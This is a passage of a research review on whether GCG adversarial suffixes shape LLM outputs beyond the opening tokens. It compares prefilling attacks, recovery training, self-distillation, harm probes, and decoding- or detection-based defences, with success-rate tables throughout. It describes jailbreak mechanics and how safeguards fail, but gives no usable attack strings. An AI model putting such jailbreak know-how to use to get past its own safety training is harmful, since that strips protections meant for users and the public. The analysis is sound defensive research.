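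Distance alone would not prevent a suffix from influencing tokens late in the response. In another experiment on the same model, Fort directly altered the internal states of the earliest tokens, which gives an attacker far more control than choosing tokens does. Placing 100 random tokens between the altered states and the target did not weaken these attacks. Even with 2,000 tokens in between, altering one token's states could force about eight tokens of output. But Fort optimised each attack for its distant target, whereas GCG never measures a suffix's effect at that distance.

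A mode of answering also doesn't require the model to keep attending to the suffix. *From Stories to Features* (2026) compared models' states with and without GCG suffixes at the last template token, just before the response begins, using a dictionary of directions that stand for recognisable concepts. The suffixes moved the states towards concepts such as generating harmful content. On Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest shifts was towards fulfilling requests written in cipher, as if the model were treating the suffix as coded instructions. Steering the model away from these directions made the attacks much less successful. These shifts are about the closest anyone has come to observing a mode of answering.

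## Whether suffixes still work on models trained to recover from a bad opening

Recovery training makes it possible to test whether a suffix does more than produce a compliant opening, because the trained models usually go back to refusing after they start to comply. If the opening is the suffix's only effect, the suffix should fail on a model that does this. It might still produce "Sure, here is how to fold a paper crane", but the model would then refuse, as it would if someone had prefilled the same words. A suffix that also acts later in the response could prevent that refusal, and would then succeed more often than prefilling does.

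### How recovery training works

Qi and colleagues started from triplets of a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. Each training example gives the model the request and the first k tokens of the harmful answer, and trains it to write the refusal from that point. In the crane example, the response would read "Start with a square sheet. I cannot help with that." The training minimises

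α E[−log p(r | x, h₍≤k₎)] + (1 − α) E[−log p(y′ | x′)]

where x′ is a harmless instruction and y′ is the original model's answer to it. The first term teaches recovery, and the second keeps the model's ordinary answers as they were. Qi's group set α to 0.2. In half of the examples k is 0, so the model practises refusing from the start, and in the other half k is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100.

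They used only 256 triplets. Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote the refusals, and a version of it that they had jailbroken by fine-tuning wrote the harmful answers. They then trained the ordinary chat model on the triplets for ten passes. The model lost little usefulness. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model on AlpacaEval, which tests how well models follow general instructions, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

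### Prefilling and GCG on the same model

The table gives attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat before and after recovery training.

| Attack | Test set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | HEx-PHI | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 10 tokens | HEx-PHI | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefilling, 20 tokens | HEx-PHI | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | HEx-PHI | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG | HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
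| GCG | AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Random sampling, no suffix | HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The training cut prefilling's success rate by more than 90% at every length, but cut GCG's by only half on HEx-PHI and 71% on AdvBench. Before the training, GCG on HEx-PHI stayed within the limit described earlier, that a suffix acting only through the opening it produces can't succeed more often than prefilling that opening. After the training, GCG succeeded there about four times as often as a 40-token prefill. Even if the new suffixes produced a compliant opening every time, the model must have continued to a harmful answer after at least 18.4% of those openings.

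This is some of the best evidence that suffixes do more than change the opening, but there are several other possible explanations.

The GCG and prefilling results on HEx-PHI come from the same 330 instructions, so the test set doesn't explain the gap between them. Test sets do matter elsewhere in the study. After the training, random sampling still worked on 11.3% of HEx-PHI but on only 1.0% of another collection, MaliciousInstruct. Only the GCG runs kept the safety-focused system prompt, but this doesn't explain the gap either. Leaving the prompt out generally makes an attack stronger, so a matched comparison would probably widen the gap.

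The reported GCG figures are averages over the best three of ten searches, because some searches never find a working suffix. The figures therefore overstate GCG's typical performance. If the other seven suffixes had all failed completely, the average over ten would be about 5.5%, close to prefilling. But the limit applies to every suffix, so even three that exceed it need an explanation. Luck in choosing the best three is unlikely to fully explain the excess, since the sampling error on a 4.5% rate over 330 instructions is only about one percentage point.

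### What a fresh search can change

Qi and colleagues searched for new suffixes against the retrained model instead of reusing the old ones. This makes it a fair test of the attack, since an old suffix might stop working just because the model's weights have changed. If only the opening matters, a new search can find a suffix that produces a given opening more reliably, but it can't change what the model does after that opening. The new searches therefore explain the remaining successes only if the new suffixes either produced openings from which the model recovers less well or weakened the recovery itself.

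The second possibility is more likely than it may seem, because GCG's objective covers every token of the target, and a model with recovery training may switch to a refusal before finishing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after the first token the retrained model has a 10% chance of switching to a refusal at each token. It would then complete a 15-token target only 23% of the time, even if the suffix always produced "Sure". A suffix that cut the chance to 1% would let it finish 87% of the time, and so would score better in GCG's search. Recovery training may therefore push GCG towards strings that suppress late refusals until the end of the target, though the suppression may not last beyond it.

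It is also plausible that the suffixes produced unfamiliar openings, though the success rates don't show which openings they produced. The harmful prefixes used in training came from a jailbroken Llama 2 and those used in testing from a jailbroken GPT-3.5, so the recovery carried over from one model's writing to another's. It may not carry over to "Sure, here is", because the training example that Qi's group print goes straight to "Step 1" without any affirmation. Lyu and colleagues also found, in their insertion test, that recovery training protected a model less well when the harmful text came in the middle of a refusal.

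Random sampling shows that the retrained model still gives some harmful answers without a suffix. But this attack keeps only the most harmful of many samples, so its 11.3% isn't comparable with GCG's 18.4%. A more useful control would prefill the retrained model with the exact openings its new suffixes produced, but leave out the suffixes. If the model then recovered, the suffixes must have been preventing recovery.

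### Why recovery may not carry over

Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, give a formal reason to doubt that a model trained on fixed refusals will recover from other openings. Let w be a compliant opening, and let R(x, w) be the probability that the model ends up refusing request x after writing w. If ρ is the probability that it writes w in the first place, the probability that it refuses x overall is

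R(x) = P(refuses without writing w) + ρ R(x, w)

When ρ is 0.001, a model that always recovers from w and one that never does differ by only 0.1 percentage points in how often they refuse, so ordinary tests would hardly distinguish them. The paper's first proposition is that training may not distinguish them either, because the two models can have exactly the same loss if the loss never depends on predictions after w.

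A second proposition covers training that also penalises harmful text. Suppose a reference answer continues "Start with a square sheet", and training lowers the probability of "Start" after a compliant opening. That probability could move to "I cannot" or to "Begin", and either shift would reduce the penalty equally.

Both proofs assume that a model's predictions in different contexts can vary independently. Real networks share parameters across contexts, and the recovery from GPT-3.5's answers shows that these networks generalise. The propositions therefore describe which behaviours a training objective allows, but they do not predict which of these a trained model will show.

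Akhondzadeh and colleagues make the argument about training on fixed refusals, but it also applies to recovery training with a fixed set of harmful prefixes. Qi's group always paired a harmful prefix with a clean request, so their examples don't include unfamiliar openings, or familiar openings with a suffix in the prompt. The loss therefore doesn't directly constrain the model in either case. These same two cases could explain GCG's remaining 18.4%.

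### Training against suffixes directly

Adversarial Self-Distillation (ASD) covers both cases by training the model on its own responses to requests altered by GCG and other attacks. A frozen copy of the model processes the same response after the clean request, and at each token the training moves the attacked model's predictions towards the copy's. This part of the training uses only responses that a judge rates as harmful. The training therefore corrects the model after openings that suffixes actually produce, while the suffix is still in its context.

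Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested suffixes as well as prefilling. On 100 harmful requests that they hadn't used in training, GCG's success rate fell from 91% to 0% on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and from 59% to 0% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They counted a request as broken if any attempt succeeded, which makes the zeros stronger evidence, although a longer search might still find a suffix that works. Compliance also fell sharply on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, from 84% to 31% for the Qwen model and from 80% to 44% for the Llama model.

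Other results in the paper are evidence against crediting these results to better recovery. An existing defence called Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), which trains on fixed refusals to a wide range of attacked requests, had already cut GCG's success to 6% on Qwen and 2% on Llama. Yet DAT's refusals are very shallow. When the researchers gave the Qwen version plain harmful requests and sampled 100,000 responses, more than 99% were identical. After eight tokens of a prefilled harmful answer, it no longer refused directly and mostly produced loops or stopped early, though it sometimes complied.

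The ASD version of Qwen kept a substantial share of its refusals after a prefill, but on Llama, ASD had no such advantage over DAT. After eight prefilled tokens, both Llama versions complied 9% of the time, and ASD explicitly refused only 6% of the time, compared with 16% for DAT. Also on Llama, one round of ordinary fine-tuning on refusals to attacked requests cut GCG's success rate to 1%, while one round of ASD with the same attack data left it at 10%.

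A model can evidently resist suffixes by refusing from the start, even if it isn't good at recovery. All three views allow for this, because a suffix has to get past the initial refusal before any later influence matters. The ASD results therefore can't settle why some suffixes still worked on Qi's retrained model, which was good at recovery. That would have required prefilling tests with a suffix in the prompt, but Akhondzadeh and colleagues ran theirs on requests without one.

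### One answer with and without its suffix

Their paper does include the per-token comparison D_t described earlier, but only for the first 20 tokens of one harmful answer. The Qwen model wrote that answer under a GCG attack early in its ASD training. They then replayed the tokens through a later version of the model, once with the suffix in the prompt and once without, keeping the weights and the text fixed.

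Without the suffix, the model gave more weight to words that led back to a refusal, even partway through the compliant answer, so the suffix was still making a refusal less likely at those points. The differences were uneven. Through most of the words that restated the request, the training signal was too small to change the probability of any displayed alternative by even one percentage point, as one would expect if a response can return to a refusal only at certain points.

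It is a single example, chosen to illustrate the training method, from a model that had already been through four rounds of ASD. There is no random string for comparison, and 20 tokens is barely longer than a long opening. The result shows that such an influence can exist, but not how common it is or how long it lasts.

The paper also proves a result that would make a full D_t curve more useful. Let K be the expected sum of D_t over everything the model writes after an opening w, with the suffix present. Applied to one model with and without a suffix s, the result is

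|R(x, s, w) − R(x, w)| ≤ √(K/2)

so the divergence after the opening limits how much the suffix can change the chance of a later refusal. In the invented example from earlier, the late divergence summed to about 0.8 nats. The bound then allows a difference of up to 63 percentage points, and the actual difference was 48. To guarantee that a suffix changes the refusal rate by less than 10 points, K would have to be below 0.02 nats for the whole remainder of the response. Few plots could show a curve that low.

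### Deeper suppression without recovery examples

Safety training can affect later parts of a response even without examples of recovery. Kumar and colleagues trained models on ordinary pairs of safe and unsafe responses, presented in order of difficulty, and raised average suppression at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0. They tested the resulting models against prefilling and suffixes.

Each cell below gives the attack success rate after standard preference training, then after training in order of difficulty. The last column averages three attacks fitted separately to each trained model. Two search for a suffix, and the third, PAIR, rewrites the whole request. The averages follow from the overall means that Kumar and colleagues report.

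| Model | 20-token prefilling | GCG suffixes from the original model | Three attacks fitted to each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 41.6% → 29.1% | 23.6% → 10.4% | 34% → 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% → 23.5% | 31.6% → 13.4% | 49% → 40% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 34.2% → 15.3% | 16.4% → 2.7% | 34% → 9% |

In relative terms, GCG's success fell by about as much as prefilling's on Qwen and by more on the other two models. This is the opposite of what happened with recovery training on Llama 2, and it is consistent with the view that suffixes work through the opening. However, these GCG suffixes came from searches on the original models, and small changes can weaken a suffix. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found that inserting one space before the suffix lowered GCG's success on the undefended Qwen model from 91% to 83%. The old suffixes may therefore have failed on the retrained models for reasons unrelated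 to depth.

The attacks fitted to each model lost less of their success than the transferred GCG suffixes. Their average success fell by 28% on Llama, 20% on Qwen and 75% on Yi, compared with 56%, 58% and 84% for GCG. PAIR may account for part of the difference, since the new training had little effect on it on Llama. The fitted attacks also used only 40 requests, against 398 for GCG. Still, the results suggest that testing with transferred suffixes overstates how well deeper training protects a model, and that the new searches in Qi's study were important.

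The prefilling column also shows why suppression is a poor measure of recovery. A suppression of 9.0, in natural logarithms, means that each token of the unsafe answer is about 8,000 times less likely than before safety training. Yet a 20-token prefill still succeeded 15% to 29% of the time. The judge scored the prefilled text along with the continuation, which probably inflates those rates somewhat. Another possible explanation, based on the second proposition of Akhondzadeh and colleagues, is that training made one harmful wording very unlikely but left others available.

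### Moving the decision later

Two other methods from 2026 have the model assess a request in writing before it answers. Since the model no longer begins with "Sure" or "I cannot", a suffix would have to influence a decision made many tokens into the output.

*ShallowDefend* rewards a model for writing the correct label, comply or refuse, after a short assessment of the user's intent. The researchers compared the trained model with an untrained one given the same instructions. Their predictions differed throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision, and then less as the reply went on. Training had moved the safety effect later in the response, but the model still wrote the reply itself largely as it would have before training.

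*ShallowDefend* started its prefilling test after the model's decision. It forced the model to write "refuse", added the first tokens of a harmful reply, and let the model continue. In the untrained models, a handful of tokens removed most of the protection. The trained Llama 3.1 model resisted short prefills well but became less resistant as they got longer, and training helped Qwen3 only slightly. *ShallowDefend* tested safety mainly on multi-turn attacks, not on suffixes. A suffix test would be informative. If a suffix's influence fades within the first few tokens, it should have trouble changing a decision that comes after a full assessment, unless it can steer the assessment from its first words.

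Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to reasoning models in *SAVeR²*. They first fine-tune a model to assess a harmful request, identify the malicious intent and give reasons for that judgment, refuse, and suggest something safer. Reinforcement learning then rewards a safety assessment in the reasoning, the absence of harmful content anywhere in the output, agreement between the reasoning and the answer, and useful advice in the answer. None of the rewards directly measures recovery from a supplied opening or resistance to a suffix.

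Rewarding a model for answers that agree with its reasoning could make harmful answers either less or more likely. When the reasoning correctly identifies a harmful request, the reward makes a refusal more likely. But if a suffix caused the model to judge the request harmless, the model would tend to carry that mistake into its answer, even if the suffix had no direct effect after that point.

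## Whether the model's recognition of harm returns during the response

A suffix can keep the model from recognising the harm in a request at the template tokens, but the response then adds harmful text to the context. By token 200, this text amounts to a paragraph or two of instructions. If the suffix blocks recognition only at the start, the model's internal states should represent the harm again as the text builds up. If the effect persists, they should represent it weakly or not at all. Recognising harm is separate from the refusals that recovery training produces, and recognition can return without changing what the model writes.

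### Re-inserting the template tokens

*Any-Depth Alignment* provides the most detailed evidence. The researchers looked for signs of harm at different depths in a response. They cut off responses from harmful and harmless conversations at several lengths and recorded two of the model's internal states at each cut. One was the state at the last token before the cut. The other was the state at a second copy of the template tokens, which they inserted after the unfinished response.

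In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the states for harmful and harmless cases overlapped at depth 0, just before the response. As more of the response was added to the context, the two groups separated clearly at the re-inserted template tokens, where the model normally starts a reply, but became more mixed at the last response token. Evidence of harm was therefore available deep in the response, but it was easy to read only at the template tokens.

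The overlap at depth 0 seems to conflict with the finding of Arditi and colleagues that template tokens distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The data may explain part of this conflict, because many of the harmless conversations came from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak-style prompts, which are probably harder to tell from harmful requests than ordinary instructions are. The researchers also judged the overlap from two-dimensional maps, which can hide a difference that exists in the full space. The conversations did not come from suffix attacks, so the overlap doesn't measure what a suffix does.

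The researchers then built a linear probe, a simple classifier that separates internal states with a single boundary. They trained it on 600,000 states at re-inserted template tokens, taken every 25 tokens over the first 500 tokens of each response. The probe was more than 99.5% accurate on new examples across several model families.

That accuracy may partly reflect where the text came from. A jailbroken GPT model wrote all the harmful responses, and the harmless ones came from other collections, so the probe could have learned to recognise one model's writing style. But a probe on the last response token could have used the same difference in style, and it was consistently less accurate. The main probe also detected most of the harmful answers that other models wrote under attack, so style can't be the whole explanation.

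### Two ways to use the signal

*Any-Depth Alignment* turns this finding into two defences. In the first, which the paper calls "rethinking", the software pauses the response at regular intervals, adds the template tokens to a temporary copy of the conversation and lets the model continue the copy for up to 20 tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the response and shows the user the refusal. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the original response continues. The second defence applies the linear probe to the re-inserted tokens and stops the response if the probe detects harm. This check doesn't require the model to generate any extra text.

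The researchers tested both on long prefills from the jailbroken GPT model. The table shows how often Gemma-2-9B refused, or a defence stopped it, after 500 tokens of a harmful answer.

| Test set | No defence | Recovery training | Rethinking | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.4% | 58.1% | 90.8% | 100.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.0% | 56.0% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| HEx-PHI | 1.3% | 47.0% | 79.2% | 99.7% |
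| StrongREJECT | 0.0% | 61.3% | 93.6% | 100.0% |

With the same request and the same 500 tokens of text, the unmodified model almost never refused on its own but usually refused after a second set of template tokens, which end the unfinished reply and start a new one. In the crane example, the model then predicts how a new reply would begin instead of what follows half a sentence about the crane's neck. Part of the effect may therefore come from interrupting the text, with no change in how strongly the model recognises harm.

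Rethinking also worked on a large commercial model. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token prefill. The researchers could not insert template tokens through Anthropic's interface, so they added another assistant turn containing only the word "assistant". The refusal rate then rose to over 95%, even after 500-token prefills.

### The same checks on GCG attacks

Those tests used no suffix. To test GCG, the researchers ran a check every 25 tokens while the model answered, and counted an attack as successful if no check detected it. In each cell below, the first figure is for 50 AdvBench requests and the second is for 100 JailbreakBench requests.

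| Model | No defence | Rethinking | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 72%, 68% | 10%, 10% | 4%, 6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56%, 55% | 12%, 17% | 2%, 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28%, 30% | 4%, 7% | 4%, 12% |
| Ministral-8B | 98%, 91% | 56%, 62% | 6%, 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86%, 84% | 46%, 51% | 16%, 18% |

The paper's main result is an average attack success rate below 3% with the probe, across GCG and three attacks that reword the request in natural language. On Qwen, however, the probe missed 16% to 18% of the GCG attacks but at most 8% of each of the other types.

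The suffix might still have been weakening the harm signal at the re-inserted tokens, which can attend to it as the original ones could. Another possible explanation is that some answers wandered off topic, since the scoring would count these as successful attacks if the probe correctly found nothing harmful in them. Llama Guard 4, a separate classifier that reads text, missed only 5% to 6% of the GCG attacks on Qwen, which suggests that most of the answers were harmful. However, such classifiers also read the request, so Llama Guard 4 may have flagged that instead.

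With Gemma, rethinking produced a refusal after 91% of the AdvBench prefills and 85% of the JailbreakBench ones. Among GCG attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, it stopped only 79% on AdvBench and 69% on JailbreakBench, even though it had many chances to catch each one. We would expect a gap in this direction if the suffix were still suppressing refusals. But the 79% figure comes from only 28 successful attacks, and the prefills, written by a model fine-tuned to be harmful, may have been more blatant than Gemma's own answers.

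A check might succeed even if the suffix is still acting, because the probe and the rethinking model also have the harmful text in context. Two hundred tokens of forbidden instructions might outweigh a suffix whose influence hasn't changed. A researcher could separate the two effects by running the check twice on the same partial answer, once with the suffix in the prompt and once with a random string in its place. The difference would measure how much the suffix still suppresses recognition of harm at that depth. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports no such comparison.

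### Harm signals at the response's own tokens

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, looked for recognition of harm without inserting anything. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and measured harmfulness and refusal as separate directions. Earlier work had found that a model can represent a request as harmful without being about to refuse it, and can be about to refuse a request it doesn't represent as harmful.

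They defined a second pair of directions for the response. Let h̄ be the average internal state over the first 32 response tokens, for harmful answers, harmless answers or refusals. Then, after scaling each to unit length,

v_harm ∝ h̄_harmful − h̄_harmless

v_refusal ∝ h̄_refusal − h̄_harmful

To obtain harmful answers, they removed the refusal direction from the model while it responded to harmful requests.

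The researchers measured harm and refusal signals in three kinds of successful jailbreak. DAN asks the model to play a character without rules, PAIR rewrites the request, and CodeAttack disguises it as a programming task. On Llama, before the response began, the harm signal was strong and the refusal signal weak for DAN prompts. For PAIR prompts, the harm signal was weak and the refusal signal strong. Both were weak for CodeAttack prompts. During the response, both signals were strong for DAN and PAIR. They were weaker for CodeAttack, but still distinguishable from those of harmless answers.

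None of these attacks uses a suffix, and neither do the attacks on which Chua and colleagues tested their defence. They left out GCG because Arditi and colleagues had already analysed it, but that analysis stopped at the last token before the response. Chua and colleagues' finding that recognition returns therefore applies to role play and rewriting, and it may or may not extend to gibberish suffixes.

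Chua and colleagues conclude that the refusal signal returns too late to redirect the answer. Timing is only one possibility. By the definition of v_refusal, the refusals behind it score higher on average than the harmful answers do:

⟨h̄_refusal, v_refusal⟩ − ⟨h̄_harmful, v_refusal⟩ = ‖h̄_refusal − h̄_harmful‖ > 0

The signal in a jailbroken answer might be well above that in a harmless answer but still too weak to produce a refusal. Even a strong reading doesn't guarantee a refusal, since the PAIR prompts scored high on refusal before the response and the model still complied. The comparison uses the token at which each attack's signal peaked, so it shows that the signals returned but not how long they lasted.

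The training method in *HARC* links the two directions, so that recognising harm should also trigger refusal. On Llama, it cut the average success rate of four attacks from 43.0% to 9.2%. Training only at prompt positions made the model about as robust, so the improvement doesn't depend on the signals that return during the response. This suggests that the model's failure to use those signals isn't the main problem. CodeAttack, which produced the weakest harm signals, still succeeded 29% of the time, down from 35% before training.

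### What a projection measures

A stronger harm signal in a harmful answer might reflect the words at the measured position more than any judgement about the request. Kwon encountered this problem in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a study of prefilling in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Kwon trained a probe to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, then measured how far the state at the start of the response pointed in the probe's harm direction. The average was 2.80 when the model was about to refuse and 0.22 when the response began with the prefill "Sure, here is", so the prefill appeared to have almost erased the model's recognition of harm.

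Results from two other prefills on the same harmful requests ruled this out. The projection was −0.11 with "Sure, here is a poem about" and −0.82 with "Here's a fun fact:", which was lower than with the attack. The projection varied with the content of the prefilled words, so Kwon treats the apparent drop only as an illustration.

In *HARC*'s response-side measurements, v_harm is the difference between the average states of harmful and harmless answers. These answers also contain different words, so a high score could mean that the model recognises the harm in what it is writing, or only that it is writing about dangerous things. *Any-Depth Alignment* partly avoids this problem by always reading the state at the same template token, though the text before that token still differs.

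Holding the token fixed may also explain why the two studies seem to disagree about ordinary response tokens. Chua and colleagues found clear signals there, but they averaged over 32 tokens to define their directions and chose the peak position for each attack. *Any-Depth Alignment* found that single response tokens at arbitrary depths separated the cases poorly. The state at one token must encode the next word, which could easily obscure a weak signal about the whole answer.

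### What a suffix cannot erase

A suffix can't remove some evidence of harm, so that evidence doesn't have to return during the response. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, located this evidence with a form of activation patching. They used pairs of prompts that differed in one word, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake. They copied the internal state at one position from the harmful run into the harmless run, then checked whether the model refused the harmless request.

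Across 40 pairs, copying the state at the harmful word or at the tokens just after it often caused a refusal. At the tokens just after the word, the effect was concentrated in the middle layers. The effect faded over the following tokens and partly returned at the last token of the prompt. In a separate test on Llama-3.2-3B, copying the state at a single position just after the harmful word caused refusals more than 60% of the time, compared with about 30% for the last token.

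All of these positions are in the prompt, so the fading doesn't show what happens as a response gets longer. Some of the fading may also come from the method, because a state copied later in the prompt can alter the states of fewer subsequent tokens.

Because a suffix can't change the states at the harmful word, Hu and colleagues built a detector that scans the middle layers at every prompt position. They trained it on about 5,500 ordinary harmful and harmless prompts, without jailbreaks, and set it to wrongly flag 10% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. It caught 85% of GCG prompts on Llama-3.1-8B, 88% on Qwen2.5-7B and 97% on Mistral-7B.

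A simpler detector, which measured one direction at the last prompt token, caught 0.4% of GCG prompts on Llama and none on Qwen. This fits the view that a suffix weakens the signal just before the response. But the detector caught only 13% of plain harmful requests on Llama and 50% on Qwen, so the suffix isn't responsible for all its failures.

At token 200, the model's context contains at least two sources of information about the harm, the original request and the model's own answer so far, but the model often continues answering.

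### Why the model continues anyway

Prefilling shows that a model can continue a harmful response even when nothing hides the harm. A prefill comes after the prompt, so it doesn't change any of the model's states in the prompt. In Kwon's tests, prefilling "Sure, here is" cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%, even though the model's states at the end of the prompt registered the harm at full strength.

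The harm signal still had some effect on whether the model refused. With a weaker prefill, "I understand you're asking", the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and complied with 29. When a refused request was compared with an accepted one, the refused request had the stronger harm signal 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer (chance is 50%). A strong prefill seems to override the model's recognition of harm rather than remove it.

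Kwon then tried to restore refusals by adding the harm direction back at different points in the response. Adding it over the first half, which included the prefill, produced refusals 42% of the time, about the same as adding it everywhere. Adding it over the second half produced refusals only 6% of the time, even at double strength. Kwon also tried a larger edit to the first half of the response, adding the average difference between the model's states when refusing and when complying. This raised the refusal rate to 74%, compared with 0% for a random change of the same size.

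However, the window was only 22 tokens long, including the prefill. The "second half" therefore begins around the twelfth token, well before most answers have given much harmful detail. A model that starts refusing there also has fewer tokens left to produce one of the phrases that Kwon counted. The experiment shows that the first dozen tokens matter more than the next dozen, but it provides little evidence about tokens much later in the response, such as the 200th.

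To find out how the prefill keeps influencing the response, Kwon blocked the first nine generated tokens from attending to it. Refusals rose from 3% to 24%, and the share of answers with harmful instructions fell from 51% to 18%. When Kwon instead blocked an equal amount of attention to other parts of the prompt, the refusal rate was 1%, so general disruption doesn't explain the rise. Blocking only later tokens' attention to the prefill had almost no effect.

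In the same experiment on the base version of the model, which had no safety training, the block still cut harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. A 7-billion-parameter base model gave similar results. Most of the prefill's influence therefore comes from the ordinary tendency to continue a text in the direction it has taken, as Lyu and colleagues argued, rather than from suppressing something that safety training added. In the safety-trained model, the block also made refusal words slightly more likely, an effect that barely appeared in the base model.

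### Direct, stored and carried influence

Kwon's results are good evidence that the opening words of a response can be enough to sustain compliance, since a few prefilled words kept small models complying while the harm signal in the prompt was intact. Once a GCG suffix has produced similar words, the model may keep complying even if the suffix stops suppressing that signal. But Kwon also notes that suffixes, unlike prefills, weaken or displace the harm signal in the prompt, so prefilling doesn't reproduce everything a suffix does.

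In the *Any-Depth Alignment* experiments, the altered template tokens stay in the cache during each check, so any influence stored in them remains. Adding a second set of template tokens usually brought back a refusal on Llama 2 and Gemma, so the first set didn't lock the model into complying. But Ben-Tov and colleagues found that the first set still mattered after a prefilled opening. Both results would make sense if the model mostly assesses a request at its template tokens and response tokens reuse that assessment. A suffix would then need to distort the assessment only once, and its influence would last until something caused the model to assess the conversation again. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

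The suffix also stays in the context during each check, so any direct influence at that depth was usually too weak to prevent a refusal. This limit on its strength applies only when the model has harmful text to assess and is starting a new reply. A much smaller influence could still matter in the middle of a sentence, where a refusal is already unlikely. Many attacks got past rethinking on Qwen and Ministral, but this doesn't show that direct influence was stronger there, because rethinking also missed many of the attacks that reworded the request. The researchers attribute those failures to the models' weaker safety training.

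Changing the computation during the response can also restore refusals while the suffix is present. In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scaled down or reversed the updates that one layer makes to the model's states, depending on how widely attention had spread since the prompt. On GCG prompts, this moved the states of Llama-3.1-8B towards the refusal direction, and the model resisted 100% of attacks, up from 60%. But the intervention can begin with the first few tokens, so it may have worked by changing the opening. Dang and colleagues did not measure whether recognition of harm returned, or how far into the response the intervention had its effect.

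## What this means for defences that inspect early output

A defence that works on the first tokens of a response can either steer the model towards a refusal and let it continue, or detect the attack and block the response. The depth of a suffix's influence matters much more for steering. A steered model still has the suffix in its context as it writes, so the defence fails if the suffix can still make it comply. A detector only needs the suffix to leave some trace in the opening, and under all three views the suffix does change the opening. Once the detector finds the attack, the software shows a fixed refusal and the model stops writing, so the suffix can't influence the rest of the response.

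### Steering the first two tokens

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found in *SafeDecoding* that "Sure" was by far the most likely first token when Vicuna-7B was under GCG attack. However, "I", "Sorry" and "As", which can all begin a refusal, were still among the most likely alternatives. Their defence therefore raises the probability of such tokens at the first two positions and then lets the model continue normally.

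To decide which tokens to promote, the defence compares the model with a more cautious copy of itself, called the expert. Xu and colleagues collected the model's own responses to 36 harmful requests, kept those that GPT-4 judged to be proper refusals, and fine-tuned the expert on them. At each of the first two positions, the software goes down both models' ranked lists of tokens until the lists share at least five. It then gives each shared token y the score

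score(y) = p(y) + α (p′(y) − p(y))

where p is the original model's probability, p′ is the expert's, and α is 3.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a suffix leads the original model to give "Sure" a probability of 0.90 and "I" 0.05. The suffix also affects the expert, which gives them 0.60 and 0.35. "Sure" then scores 0.90 − 3 × 0.30 = 0, and "I" scores 0.05 + 3 × 0.30 = 0.95. The response begins with "I", even though both models gave "Sure" the higher probability. The expert therefore doesn't have to resist the attack by itself, as long as the suffix affects it less than it affects the original model.

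The defence cut GCG's success rate from 100% to 4% on Vicuna-7B and from 32% to 0% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The average harmfulness rating that GPT-4 gave the responses, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 4.70 to 1.12 for Vicuna and from 2.48 to 1.00 for Llama 2. These results are close to those of the defence described earlier that forces only the first token. Xu and colleagues measured side effects by the quality of ordinary answers rather than by a false-positive rate. On the 10-point MT-Bench scale, quality fell from 6.70 to 6.63 for Vicuna and from 6.38 to 6.07 for Llama 2.

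*SafeDecoding* relies on the first view, that the opening shapes the rest of the response. Consistent with this, steering more than two tokens made little further difference on Vicuna. But in 31 of 250 responses, the model first refused and then complied. The study's success measure would miss many such cases, because it counts an attack as failed whenever the response contains a stock refusal phrase. GPT-4's low ratings suggest that the GCG tests on these two models produced few harmful answers. Still, a 12% relapse rate is high for a defence that stops acting after the second token. Xu and colleagues give only the total, so it isn't clear whether the suffixes caused the relapses or the models were simply inconsistent.

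### Detecting an attack from the first tokens

In *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025) inspect the token probabilities at the start of a response instead of its words. Their detector, SPD, takes the negative logarithms of the 50 highest token probabilities at each of the first five positions, giving 250 numbers per request. They train a simple classifier on these numbers to distinguish successful attacks from harmless requests. For a harmless request, the model usually has one or two likely first tokens, while the attacks they examined tended to spread the probability over more tokens.

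*LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes FJD, a method that uses only the model's confidence in its first token, measured as the probability of the most likely option. FJD flags a request if this confidence falls below a threshold. It makes two adjustments to widen the gap in confidence between attacks and harmless requests. It puts a sentence such as "You are a good Assistant" before the request, which tends to raise confidence more for harmless requests. It also divides the model's token scores by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities.

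An example from the paper shows why the temperature matters. If a model chooses among three tokens with scores of 10, 9 and 1, its confidence in the top token is 0.73. With scores of 10, 8 and 8, it is 0.79. Dividing all the scores by 2 changes these figures to 0.62 and 0.58, so confidence is now lower in the second case. The adjusted figure depends more on how the model spreads probability over the alternatives.

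The table gives each detector's results only for GCG. SPD has two false-positive figures, the first for general instructions from AlpacaEval and the second for factual questions from QNLI.

| Detector | Model | GCG attacks detected | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPD | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 99.8% | 0.3%, 0.0% |
| SPD | Llama 3 | 98.0% | 2.3%, 1.9% |
| SPD | Vicuna-13B | 99.0% | 12.5%, 11.7% |
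| SPD | GPT-3.5 | 71.0% | 13.0%, 7.6% |
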